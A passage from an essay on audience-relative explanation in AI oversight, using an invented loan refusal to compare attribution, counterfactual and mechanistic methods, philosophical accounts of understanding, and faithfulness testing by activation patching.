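# Audience-relative explanation in AI oversight

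## Fixing the decision and the reader an explanation serves

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to show how AI systems work and why they produce the results they do. An interpretability output is anything its methods produce for that purpose, such as a chart, a rule, a diagram of internal parts or a sentence. The people who receive these outputs usually have a decision to make and must answer for it. An engineer decides whether to release a system, an auditor whether to certify it, and a court whether to overturn one of its results. These are oversight decisions, and an output that helps with one of them may be no use for another.

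*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts with a developer and a regulator who both read the same feature-attribution chart carefully but disagree about whether it explains anything. (Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a result.) Suppose the chart concerns a refused loan and shows that income contributed most. The developer, who meant the system to weigh income heavily, is satisfied. The regulator wants to know whether the lender treats applicants from two districts alike, which a chart about one applicant doesn't show. The paper notes that researchers judge such charts by their faithfulness (how accurately they represent the system), sparsity (how few items they list) and stability (whether a second run gives the same picture). These properties all concern the chart's relation to the model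 and tell us little about whether it answers the reader's question.

They also do not settle intelligibility, which is how far a given reader can follow and use an output with the knowledge and time they have. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, treat accuracy and intelligibility as independent, so an output can be perfectly accurate and still unusable. Part of the reason is that explanation tools have mainly served developers. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, reported on a one-day workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. They concluded that the tools mostly helped developers debug their own models and rarely reached users or regulators.

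### Why a network stays opaque when every weight is visible

A neural network is a long calculation. It multiplies each input by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum (such as one that turns negative sums into zero), and feeds the results into another layer of the same kind. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit past examples. Engineers therefore don't choose the weights' values, but anyone who has the file that stores them can read them all.

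Reading the weights does not help much, because the effect of one weight depends on the others. A positive weight on income in the first layer may raise or lower the final risk score, depending on the signs of the weights in later layers. A sum that comes to zero for one applicant, and so has no effect on that applicant's score, may strongly affect another's. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not map neatly onto individual weights.

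Zednik takes his definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the things the person could cite to explain a result. On this view, a system can be opaque to one person and not to another. A bank teller needs to know that the loan system expects the year of birth before the month, and a back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the system has come to associate a foreign birthplace with default. Only the engineer needs to know the variables between input and output. For several of these people, Zednik observes, making the system transparent means looking outside it, at the facts about the world that its numbers track.

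### Five outputs for one refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a network to assign risk points to each applicant. The average applicant gets 3, and the lender refuses anyone with 10 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 gets 12.

A feature attribution divides the 9-point difference between this applicant and the average one among the model's inputs, assigning 4 points to income, 3 to the size of the loan, and 2 to missed payments. SHAP, probably the best-known method, calculates such scores by comparing the model's predictions with different combinations of inputs present and absent.

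A surrogate model is a simple model built to imitate a complex one. Here it might be a rule: refuse if income is under £35,000 and the applicant has missed a payment. Some surrogates imitate the whole model, while others, such as those built by LIME, imitate it only for inputs close to a particular case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that small changes to the input can give a different LIME explanation of the same prediction. The categories can overlap, and Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) classify SHAP as a surrogate method in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*.

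A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017), the lender refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000, but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network in terms of its internal parts. For this applicant, it might produce a diagram in which a small group of units combines income with missed payments and feeds the result into the risk score. The researcher tests the diagram by switching those units off and checking whether the score changes as predicted.

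Language models can also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The loan model in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) writes a reasoning trace, then an explanation for either a loan professional or a consumer, and finally its prediction. The trace and explanation may not match the computation behind the prediction.

Strictly, most of what a method extracts is raw material for an explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) reserves the word "explanation" for the result of selecting from the extracted causes and relationships, putting them in context and presenting them to a particular person.

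### Roles, and what a role leaves open

The usual way to identify an explanation's reader is by role. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues distinguish six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by those decisions, and data-subjects are the people whose records were used in training. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

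In a loan case, the lender's counter staff are operators, their seniors are executors, and the applicant is a decision-subject. In a bail case, the judge who consults a risk tool is the executor and may be the operator as well. The defendant is the decision-subject, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners if they appeal. Creators want explanations that help them improve performance, while decision-subjects want to know why a decision was made, often so they can challenge or change it. An examiner looking into an old decision needs the explanation as it stood at the time, so somebody must have stored it or be able to regenerate it exactly.

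Tomsett and his co-authors call their model of roles a first draft, and they could not agree on whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when software recommends a treatment. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues go further in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), arguing that roles conflate what a person knows with what they need. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having the developer's training. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnosis, but they can understand very different accounts of it.

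They therefore describe readers' knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it may concern machine learning, the subject the data are about, or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels: two broad goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives (including debugging a model, checking compliance and contesting a decision), and specific tasks (such as judging whether one prediction is reliable). Different kinds of people may share the same objective. The applicant, a lawyer or an activist may contest a loan refusal, and an applicant who knows nothing about machine learning may be the first to spot an error in the model. Their own loan example concerns the social setting. They argue that an account of skewed training data is incomplete if it omits redlining, the practice of denying credit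 to whole neighbourhoods, which helped to skew the data.

This criticism seems right, although it is hard to design for every combination. Dhar and colleagues warn against relying on job titles, but then rate patients and customers "low" on both technical and domain knowledge, which is the sort of shortcut Suresh and her co-authors criticize. A workable compromise is to start with the decision the explanation serves, which determines most of the explanation, and then fit the wording to what the individual reader knows. Here are five readers for the refused loan.

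| Reader | Decision | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Repair, retrain or release the model | Which inputs or internal parts produced this score, and what happens if they change? |
| Auditor | Certify the system or withhold the certificate | Does it meet the stated standard across all applicants? |
| Judge | Let the refusal stand or overturn it | Did the lender refuse this applicant on a ground the law allows? |
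| Person affected | Accept, reapply or contest | What would have had to be different, and was the refusal a mistake? |
| Regulator | Permit, restrict or penalise the system's use | Does it put some group at a disadvantage, and will that continue? |

### One output, several questions

All five could ask, "why did the lender refuse?" The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes, held that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". The applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than made an offer. The regulator wants to know why this district has more refusals rather than the same share as the one next door. *GFGE* (2026) lists the things a person may ask for: a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern. One chart is unlikely to supply them all.

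The invented lender's chart does not show the applicant what would reverse the refusal. It gives income 4 points, loan size 3 and missed payments 2. If the points simply add up, which is the most favourable assumption for the chart, and raising income to £45,000 removes its 4, the applicant drops from 12 to 8 and gets the loan. But if the lender refused at 7 points instead of 10, the applicant would also have to ask for a smaller loan, which would bring the total to 5. At a limit of 4, even both changes would fail. The chart is identical in all three cases because it describes the score, while the refusal also depends on the lender's limit. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make this argument against using importance scores to explain decisions in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, though they acknowledge that the scores were not designed for that purpose.

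Adding detail does not make an explanation suit its reader. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a rejected applicant who receives the hundred most important features from SHAP when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. Calderon and Reichart note that a regulator, by contrast, may need to know only that the model performs about equally well on two groups, which a table of results can show without any view of the model's workings. A circuit diagram shows those workings in detail, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists mechanistic interpretability, which produces such diagrams, as a method for researchers, "not yet a compliance instrument".

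Readers do not reliably notice when an explanation does not answer their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about an applicant for a higher credit limit, whom a small neural network had scored 31. The interviewers showed them an attribution chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as one input varied. For each explanation, they asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what would bring the score to 50.

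The chart contains answers only to the questions about what mattered and what hurt, the counterfactual only to the one about reaching 50, and the curves only to the two about changes. The participants read each explanation correctly but then made up answers that it did not contain. Seven of the nine took the inputs named in the counterfactual to be the most important ones. All nine ranked the inputs by the shape of the curves. Four thought they could tell from the chart which way to move an input, but the chart does not show whether a value counts against an applicant because it is too high or because it is too low.

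### Separate explanations or one record

One response is to give every reader a separate explanation, and there is some evidence for it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people saw explanation charts with and without text about the charts written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, and those with the least experience of such charts gained most. However, these are self-ratings, and the experiment did not test whether participants understood more.

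That matters because the translation can be wrong. The credit-risk system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) produced texts that misstated whether factors had raised or lowered the risk, although the prompt had given each factor's direction. A reader's liking for a format is not a safeguard. In a study that *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes, people with a background in AI trusted raw numbers more than was warranted because numbers suggested logical reasoning, and people without one did so because they could not understand the numbers.

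Bordt and Raidl (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that in most situations where an explanation is demanded, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, and that explanations produced after the fact are ambiguous enough for the provider to exploit. A lender who tailors one account to the applicant and another to the regulator can choose the more flattering material for each, and neither will see the other's version.

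*Explanation for Whom?* proposes a single record instead. It would contain answers to several legitimate questions about the same decision, with each answer labelled by question and any divergence between them visible. The paper calls this property hospitality. For the refused loan, the record might include the score and the cut-off, the attribution chart, the counterfactual, and refusal rates by district. The first three could show an ordinary refusal based on income, while the last showed twice as many refusals in the applicant's district as in the one next to it. The record would keep both findings for the judge and the regulator to deal with.

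The labels need thought from the start. Xuan and colleagues showed participants all three outputs on one screen, which together answered all four questions, but the participants mostly kept their earlier misreadings, and some took the extra material as confirmation. In an online follow-up with 316 people, a conversational tool did help. It told readers when an output could not support their conclusion, explained why, and offered one that could. Neither study included a judge or a regulator, so how far the result applies to them is a guess.

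A single record has other drawbacks. The lender still compiles it, so it only partly answers Bordt and Raidl's objection. Counterfactuals can help people game the model, and training records may expose other customers, which is why Tomsett and colleagues suggest different levels of access for different roles. A mixed arrangement is probably more defensible, in which the applicant gets a short, plainly worded letter and every statement in it refers to an entry that the court and the regulator can also open.

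## What a reader who understands can do

The applicant can believe every sentence of an accurate, plainly worded letter from the lender and still not understand the refusal. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives a well-known example. A family comes home to find that its house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, the chief answers that the wiring was faulty, and the boy believes him. The boy has learned the cause from a reliable source, so he seems to know why the house burned down. Pritchard denies that he understands why, because he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". Stephen Grimm retells the case, with his own son as the boy, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*.

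A loan applicant who reads "your income was too low" is in much the same position. They know why they were refused, but not whether £35,000 would have been enough or whether they would have been approved for a smaller loan.

Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, finds a further gap in a similar case, where a climate scientist tells a listener that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet. The listener can't explain how the gases do this, and the only reason he can give for believing the claim is that an expert said so. People who must answer for a decision often need better reasons than that, although philosophers dispute whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something.

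Not everyone accepts Pritchard's verdict. Grimm suggests that the boy may not follow the chief's sentence well enough to believe it, in which case he doesn't know the cause either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports another reply, that the boy may understand a little, just as people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few know the chemistry. This reply is more useful for oversight because it shifts the question from whether a reader understands to how much, and for what purpose.

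The boy has little or no understanding-why, which means grasping why something happened well enough to reason about similar and altered cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this from objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject, such as global warming or a lending model. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about how. That person can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883, because answering takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Páez follows Grimm in concluding that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale. If so, understanding an AI system's decision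 requires understanding something about the system.

### Grasping

Philosophers usually say that a person who understands "grasps" or "sees" how things are connected, but these words are metaphors. Grimm explains them with arithmetic. Someone who doesn't add 207 and 86 themselves may accept 293 from a calculator and so know the sum. If a friend tells them that the answer is *necessarily* 293, they gain another true belief but still don't see why it could not be otherwise. Someone who works out the sum does see why. Grimm thinks that grasping a cause is similar. It requires seeing how a change in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in another, and not just assenting to one more sentence.

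He compares what the person has in mind to a map that moves. Dots on the map stand for things that can vary, and arrows show what depends on what. On a map of the invented loan model, arrows would run from income, loan size and missed payments to the risk score, and from the score and the lender's limit to the decision. A reader who grasps this map can change a value and follow the arrows to work out the new score and decision. If the points again add up, and each change removes all the points for its input, asking for a smaller loan lowers the applicant's score from 12 to 9, and the applicant gets the loan. Clearing the missed payments instead lowers the score from 12 to 10, and the applicant is still refused.

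Grasping can also go badly wrong. In his dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005), Grimm admits that astrologers and conspiracy theorists "see" connections too. He concludes that the capacity is reliable only if a person's background beliefs are good. The people in Xuan and colleagues' interviews who misread a correct counterfactual went wrong in this way, because they had a false belief about what such statements list.

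Alison Hills describes grasping as a set of abilities. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) summarizes her view that a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Hills gives the example of someone who accepts from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes. This person may be unable to say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions.

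Baumberger revises the list so that the person must be able to reason both from a changed cause to its result and from a changed result back to its cause. In the loan example, a person who can do this would work out that a smaller loan would have brought an offer. If they heard that a neighbour with the same income and missed payments got an offer, they would infer that the neighbour must have asked for less.

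Kareem Khalifa thinks that all this makes understanding sound more special than it is. In his view, understanding why something happened means knowing a correct explanation of it. The abilities involved are "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them whenever they test explanations and reject the bad ones. Emily Sullivan adds that ordinary knowledge also takes abilities. For example, a driver knows that the traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. On this account, the boy in Pritchard's story only needs more knowledge about how bad wiring starts fires.

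Baumberger replies that a person could have the extra knowledge but be unable to apply it to a new situation. A clerk might memorize the lender's manual, including the points and the limit, and still be unable to tell an applicant how a smaller loan would affect the result. Khalifa could answer that the clerk doesn't really know the explanation, which makes the disagreement look partly verbal. The disagreement matters less for oversight than for philosophy. Memorized sentences and usable knowledge look the same until somebody poses a new case, so there is good reason to ask for the abilities whichever theory is right. Khalifa's work also adds an ability missing from Hills's list, judging between competing explanations. A court needs this ability when the lender says income decided the application and the applicant says the postcode did.

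### Why this result and not that one

In a 1980 book, Bas van Fraassen gave a fuller account of the unspoken "rather than" in why-questions. He treated an explanation as an answer to a question with three parts: a topic (what happened), a set of alternatives that might have happened instead, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. The context of the question supplies the alternatives and the standard. If someone asks why a house burned down rather than stayed standing, the answer is the wiring. If they ask why it burned down on Tuesday rather than on Monday, the answer may be the heater that somebody switched on that morning.

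Grimm's dissertation suggests a reason that questions take this form. A situation puzzles people only because they think it might have been otherwise, and they want to find out what the difference between the possibilities depends on. Someone who could not imagine the lender making an offer would have no reason to ask why it refused.

Van Fraassen also held that a good answer "favours" what happened, by making it more probable relative to the alternatives. Wesley Salmon objected that people understand improbable events just as well as probable ones. When two brown-eyed parents have a blue-eyed child, the same genetics explains both that child and a brown-eyed sibling. This matters for oversight because the results that lead a court or regulator to examine a system are often unusual. An overseer who accepted only explanations that made a result probable would have no explanation for a rare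 error.

Páez complains that AI researchers confuse contrastive questions with requests for counterfactual explanations. "Why did the lender refuse the loan rather than offer it?" is about what happened, so the answer has to be a fact, such as the applicant's income of £30,000. "What would have led the lender to offer the loan?" has a hypothetical answer, such as an income of £45,000. A judge reviewing the refusal needs the fact, while an applicant who plans to try again can do more with the hypothetical.

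### The feeling of understanding

If the reader's question determines which answers are relevant, explanation may seem to be a matter of taste. Páez rejects van Fraassen's theory for this reason, saying it lacks "any sort of objectivity". The philosopher of science Carl Hempel had a similar worry and wanted to keep explanation separate from understanding. He pointed out in 1966 that a bad explanation can resolve somebody's puzzlement, but "however satisfactory these answers may be psychologically", scientific claims must be objectively testable. Many people find conspiracy theories satisfying, for example, and a sound explanation may leave its audience unsatisfied.

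Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that something can have a psychological component without being subjective. Knowledge includes belief, which is a state of mind, yet few people conclude that knowledge is subjective. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. A mechanic may diagnose an unfamiliar engine without any flash of insight, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

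Hempel's own theory also shows what goes wrong when an account of explanation leaves out understanding. He held that to explain an event is, in the basic case, to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Grimm's dissertation gives a famous counterexample: no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant; this man takes them; therefore he does not become pregnant. Every statement is true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant. Critics rejected the theory because deductions like this one give no understanding. An AI system's owner could give an equally empty explanation, such as "Our model refuses everyone who scores 12 and has a red front door." That may be true, and it may cover the applicant, but the door makes no difference to the decision.

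A reasonable position is that the reader's purposes determine which question to ask, but the correct answer depends on how the system works. The regulator is entitled to ask about districts even if the applicant asks about income, and an answer that satisfies either of them may still be false.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) proposes that an explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant what-if questions, its content is reasonably accurate, and the audience is not just guessing well. He requires more than trust because he worries that a hypnotic explanation could make cancer doctors trust a diagnostic system.

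In Kim's example, a bank has turned down a black applicant for a mortgage. The bank submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications, five under white identities and five under black ones, and the AI accepts all five white applicants but only two black ones. It had learned that African American names go with poor postcodes, and poverty with trouble repaying. The applicant passes Kim's test by saying that a whiter-sounding name would have made approval more likely. This is a weak test because the applicant suspected discrimination from the start and could have given the same answer before hearing the explanation. The idea behind it is still sound if the questions are ones the reader would probably have got wrong without the explanation.

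### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Kim asks only for reasonable accuracy, taking a side in a long dispute. Philosophers call knowledge factive because nobody can know something false. Most think understanding-why is factive too. If a man believes an arsonist burned down his house when the wiring caused the fire, he does not understand why it burned down, even if his explanation is coherent.

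It is harder to say how much truth objectual understanding requires. Jonathan Kvanvig and others hold that a person's central beliefs about the subject must be true, but that peripheral errors do no great harm. If every belief had to be true, an expert would lose all understanding through one trivial mistake. If none did, a consistent hallucination could count as understanding, and it would make no sense for a student who gets a bad grade to say, "I thought I understood this."

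Catherine Elgin argues that even this asks for too much. A child of seven or eight who learns that humans descended from apes is wrong on a central point, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly, an ape. She still understands evolution better than someone who denies it. Copernicus believed that the earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later astronomers gave up the idea of absolute space, which both had relied on. Elgin says that each step improved people's understanding of the planets, although nobody claims that science has reached the final truth about them.

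One reply is that people can use a falsehood without believing it. Physicists know that the ideal gas law describes a gas that does not exist, and they teach it that way. A physicist who took the law literally would understand gases less well. This seems right about physicists, but it doesn't cover the child or Copernicus, who believed what they said. Perhaps they still understood something because their beliefs were rough versions of truths. Humans did come from earlier animals that were not human, and the planets' motions do make more sense with the sun at the centre.

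Páez extends Elgin's attack to understanding-why. An engineer investigates a collapsed bridge with Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, and Páez rightly finds it absurd to say that she therefore cannot understand why the bridge fell. But her case differs from that of the man who blames an arsonist, because he has the wrong cause altogether. If she concludes that a girder was overloaded, she has the right cause and has used a slightly inaccurate theory to work out the load.

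The comparison suggests that an explanation used in AI oversight may round numbers or leave things out as long as it answers the reader's question and is right about what the result depended on. Telling an applicant "Income contributed nearly half" might be accurate enough if the exact figure was 44 per cent, but "Income decided it" would not be if the postcode decided it. Philosophers call deliberate departures from the truth, such as rounding and omission, idealizations, and how far a designer should take them depends on what the reader has to decide.

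### Páez's case for starting with understanding

Most research on explaining AI begins with a method and then asks whether people understand its output. Páez wants researchers to first say what it means for a given person to understand a system, and only then choose the means, which need not be explanations in the traditional sense. A subway map distorts distances and misplaces tunnels, but these inaccuracies help passengers understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are correct.

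Philosophers of science have normally required explanations to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet that requirement for a deep neural network, because its successes and failures cannot be traced to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. This claim is too strong. Anyone with the file can read the weights, and if a researcher switches off a group of units and the risk score falls, the researcher has learned something true about what produced the score, though such findings are usually partial and may be of no use to an applicant.

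His argument about readers is more convincing. A physics student can expect to master the field's best explanations eventually, but a doctor or parole officer who uses an AI system will never become a computer scientist, so an explanation that only a computer scientist can follow is no use to them, however correct it is. He adds that a good explanation does not automatically produce trust. Trusting a result means acting on it, and two people with the same information may reasonably act differently if one has far more to lose.

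Páez also sets a high standard for understanding. He distinguishes knowing what a thing is for from knowing how it works. An alarm clock rings because its owner set it for seven, and also because a circuit closed. Many tools for explaining AI show only which inputs go with which outputs, which he thinks is not enough. Patterns in past data may stop holding when conditions change, and a record of past accuracy cannot settle who is to blame for a harmful result. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez says that a counterfactual explanation shows a person how to change the output but not why the output changes. He cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues on heat maps that mark which parts of an image influenced a network's label. The maps gave people very limited help in predicting what the network would do with new images.

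That standard suits an auditor better than an applicant. An applicant who only wants to reapply next month can act on the £45,000 figure without knowing why income affects the model's decision, as long as the lender keeps the same model and limit. Páez himself accepts that people are content to take film recommendations without understanding them, because so little is at stake. So how much a person needs to understand varies with the decision, and a standard for oversight has to specify which abilities each decision requires.

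### Six abilities and the decisions that need them

Speith and colleagues describe understanding in terms of six groups of abilities, which they illustrate with an AI system that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager. They propose this because they think phrases such as "sufficient understanding", which they found in the draft of the European Union's AI Act, do not specify who must understand what.

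*Recognizing* means taking in what a piece of information stands for. The manager recognizes that the system has put an applicant called April in tenth place, which is enough to follow its advice but little else. *Assessing* means judging accurately when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate or too risky. Common sense is sometimes enough, as when an image classifier labels a person a gorilla, but judging fairness may require information about how the system reached its result. *Predicting* means anticipating what the system will do. A careers consultant who has seen many of its rankings may predict that April will do well at a certain company without knowing how the system works.

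*Intervening* means acting on the system to reach a goal, which requires reasoning backwards from the desired result to the change that would produce it. April can intervene by changing her application, and a developer can intervene by changing the model. *Explaining* means stating the causes of a result, or describing the parts of a system and how they interact. It may take less technical skill than intervening, but the explainer has to put the understanding into words. *Designing* means specifying which parts a system needs, how to arrange them and how they work together. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, because the engineer never specifies how the finished network does its job. By this measure, the people who built the lender's model lack the highest form of understanding of it.

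Speith and colleagues arrange the six abilities in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, intervening and explaining side by side near the top, and designing above them. They warn that people need not gain the abilities in this order. An engineer may be able to explain every step of a calculation but not assess the result, because they don't know enough about lending or the law. Speith and colleagues also match some abilities to people. April must assess whether the system treated her unfairly, and must intervene if she wants a better result next time. An outside auditor must assess the system's overall statistics and predict that it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. A developer who has to correct an unfair system must intervene on its workings.

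The paper does not discuss judges or regulators, but its method extends to both. The table applies the method to the refused loan. All five readers must also be able to recognize what the output means.

| Reader | Abilities the decision requires | What this means for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Explaining and intervening to repair the model; assessing and predicting to release it | Trace the 12 points to parts of the model, change those parts, and anticipate the scores of new applicants |
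| Auditor | Assessing and predicting | Judge whether the scores meet the standard across all applicants, and whether they will continue to |
| Judge | Assessing and explaining | Judge whether the ground for refusal was lawful, and give reasons for the ruling |
| Person affected | Intervening to reapply; assessing to accept or contest | Find a change that brings the score below 10, or notice a missed payment that never happened |
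| Regulator | Assessing and predicting; intervening to set conditions | Judge refusal rates by district, anticipate next year's, and choose a condition that would change them |

None of these decisions requires being able to design a model, with one possible exception. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers should not use opaque models where the stakes are high, and should instead build models simple enough to read. A regulator who adopted her view would in effect be asking lenders to be able to design models, since a complete explanation of a model that simple amounts to a design for it.

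Abilities are not a perfect measure of understanding. A reader may repeat an explanation without grasping it, or predict correctly by luck when there are only two possible outcomes. Speith and colleagues answer that neither of these is the ability in question, and that an examiner can expose both by asking for the explanation in other words or by posing a range of altered cases. They rule out asking people whether they feel they understand. Someone may also understand but be unable to show it, for instance if they are poor at putting things into words. That would be a serious objection to a definition of understanding, but it matters less for a judge, who has to put the reasons into words anyway.

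The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and doubts that anyone needs a theory of understanding here. She argues that if the aim is fairness, people should check for it directly rather than rely on vague psychological notions. She is right about some decisions. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's refusals last year fell more heavily on one district can count them. But the regulator can't predict from the count alone whether the pattern will continue after the lender retrains the model or moves into a new town, and needs that prediction to decide whether to permit the system.

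## Finding out whether an explanation is faithful

Predicting what a lender's model will do next year requires an accurate explanation of the model. Researchers have to check the explanation's accuracy before anyone rewrites it for a judge or an applicant. They already have the model's weights, which describe it completely but explain very little, because each weight's effect depends on the others.

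Researchers can measure every activation in a network (the number a unit produces for a given input) exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part of the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare them to a physicist who knows every particle in the universe and can move each one at will, but who might still be unable to say why it is raining.

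They follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in linking understanding to compression. People understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description that lets them reproduce the observations or predict new ones. A long table of a pendulum's positions can be shortened to one equation and a starting point. A list of random numbers has no pattern, so it can't be shortened and there is nothing in it to understand. If the lender's model only adds points, a million applicants' scores can be shortened to one line: start at 3, then add 4 for low income, 3 for a large loan and 2 for missed payments.

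Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand, because brevity alone doesn't make something understandable. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but harder to read. Similarly, a model's weights are far shorter than a list of its output for every possible application, but no easier to understand. The definition therefore includes a reader, and it leaves open how short an explanation can be while remaining fully faithful.

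### The same outputs by different steps

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if it also gets the intermediate steps right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness more precisely, saying that the values the explanation gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations at that layer over a stated range of inputs.

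Suppose the lender's model considers only three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. One procedure starts at 3 and adds the points for each fact. Another looks up the total in a table of the eight possible combinations. Both give every applicant the same score, so no test of outputs could tell them apart. If the lender decides that low income should lower the score by 3 points instead of 4, an engineer has to change one number in the first procedure but four of the eight table entries in the second. Changing a single entry would alter the scores of only those applicants with that combination of facts.

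Researchers can rarely test every input, which creates another danger. Two procedures may agree on everything the researchers tried and then differ on something new. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about networks: two of them can fit their training data equally well and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training happened to find. Behavioural faithfulness is usually enough for an applicant who wants to reapply, but a researcher who has to repair the model needs to know about the steps. (The same distinction applies to a language model's written reasoning.)

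### Activation patching

One way to test a claim about the steps a network takes is to switch units off. Another is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

In the running example, the applicant scores 12 with an income of £30,000 and would score 8 with £45,000. A researcher wants to know which parts of the network carry the effect of the low income. The researcher measures this effect by F, the number of points the score is above 8.

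1. Run the network on the real application (the "clean" input) and record every component's activation. F is 4.0.
2. Run it on the same application with the income changed to £45,000 (the "corrupted" input). F is 0.0.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value recorded in step 1, and note the new F.
4. Repeat step 3 for each of the other components.

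The effect of a component k, in the version that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, is the score after patching minus the corrupted score:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted input, with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted input)

Suppose patching one component raises F from 0.0 to 3.0 and patching another raises it from 0.0 to 1.0, so their effects are 3.0 and 1.0. The researcher may conclude that, for this applicant and this change of income, the first component's activation alone is enough to restore three quarters of the effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researcher changed only that activation.

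The researcher has to patch both components together to find out whether they are the whole mechanism. Adding 3.0 and 1.0 isn't enough, because the second component may affect the score only by sending a signal to the first. In that case, patching both would restore only 3.0, and the last point would have to come from somewhere else.

The result also doesn't show that the network needs either component, since it may have another way to reach the same score. Lan and colleagues say researchers should also check that a proposed mechanism is minimal. They remove each component from the mechanism in turn and see whether the remaining components match the full model less well. If removing a component makes no difference, it doesn't belong in the explanation.

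Calling the first component "the income detector" would be a further step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for such a label from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about income, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent income, so that a researcher can make the network treat £45,000 as £30,000. The patching result is good evidence for the third condition. But the component might instead represent "cannot afford this loan", which also changes when income does. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need applications with the same income but different loan sizes.

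The result also depends on the researcher's choice of measure and corrupted input. Measured in points, the first component matters three times as much as the second. But the lender refuses at 10, and patching the first component gives a score of 11, while patching the second gives 9. Measured by decisions, only the first component has an effect. Lan and colleagues warn that changing the measure can even reverse the ranking of components. They add that a badly chosen corrupted input can put the network into a state that normal inputs would never produce. Deleting the income altogether might do this if every real application includes one, and the measured effects could then be spurious.

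### Two explanations of one small network

Two groups of experts ran into these problems on a task much simpler than lending. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Researchers trained small networks to take any two rearrangements and name the one that combines them. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements the symmetric group S5 and have long known its structure.

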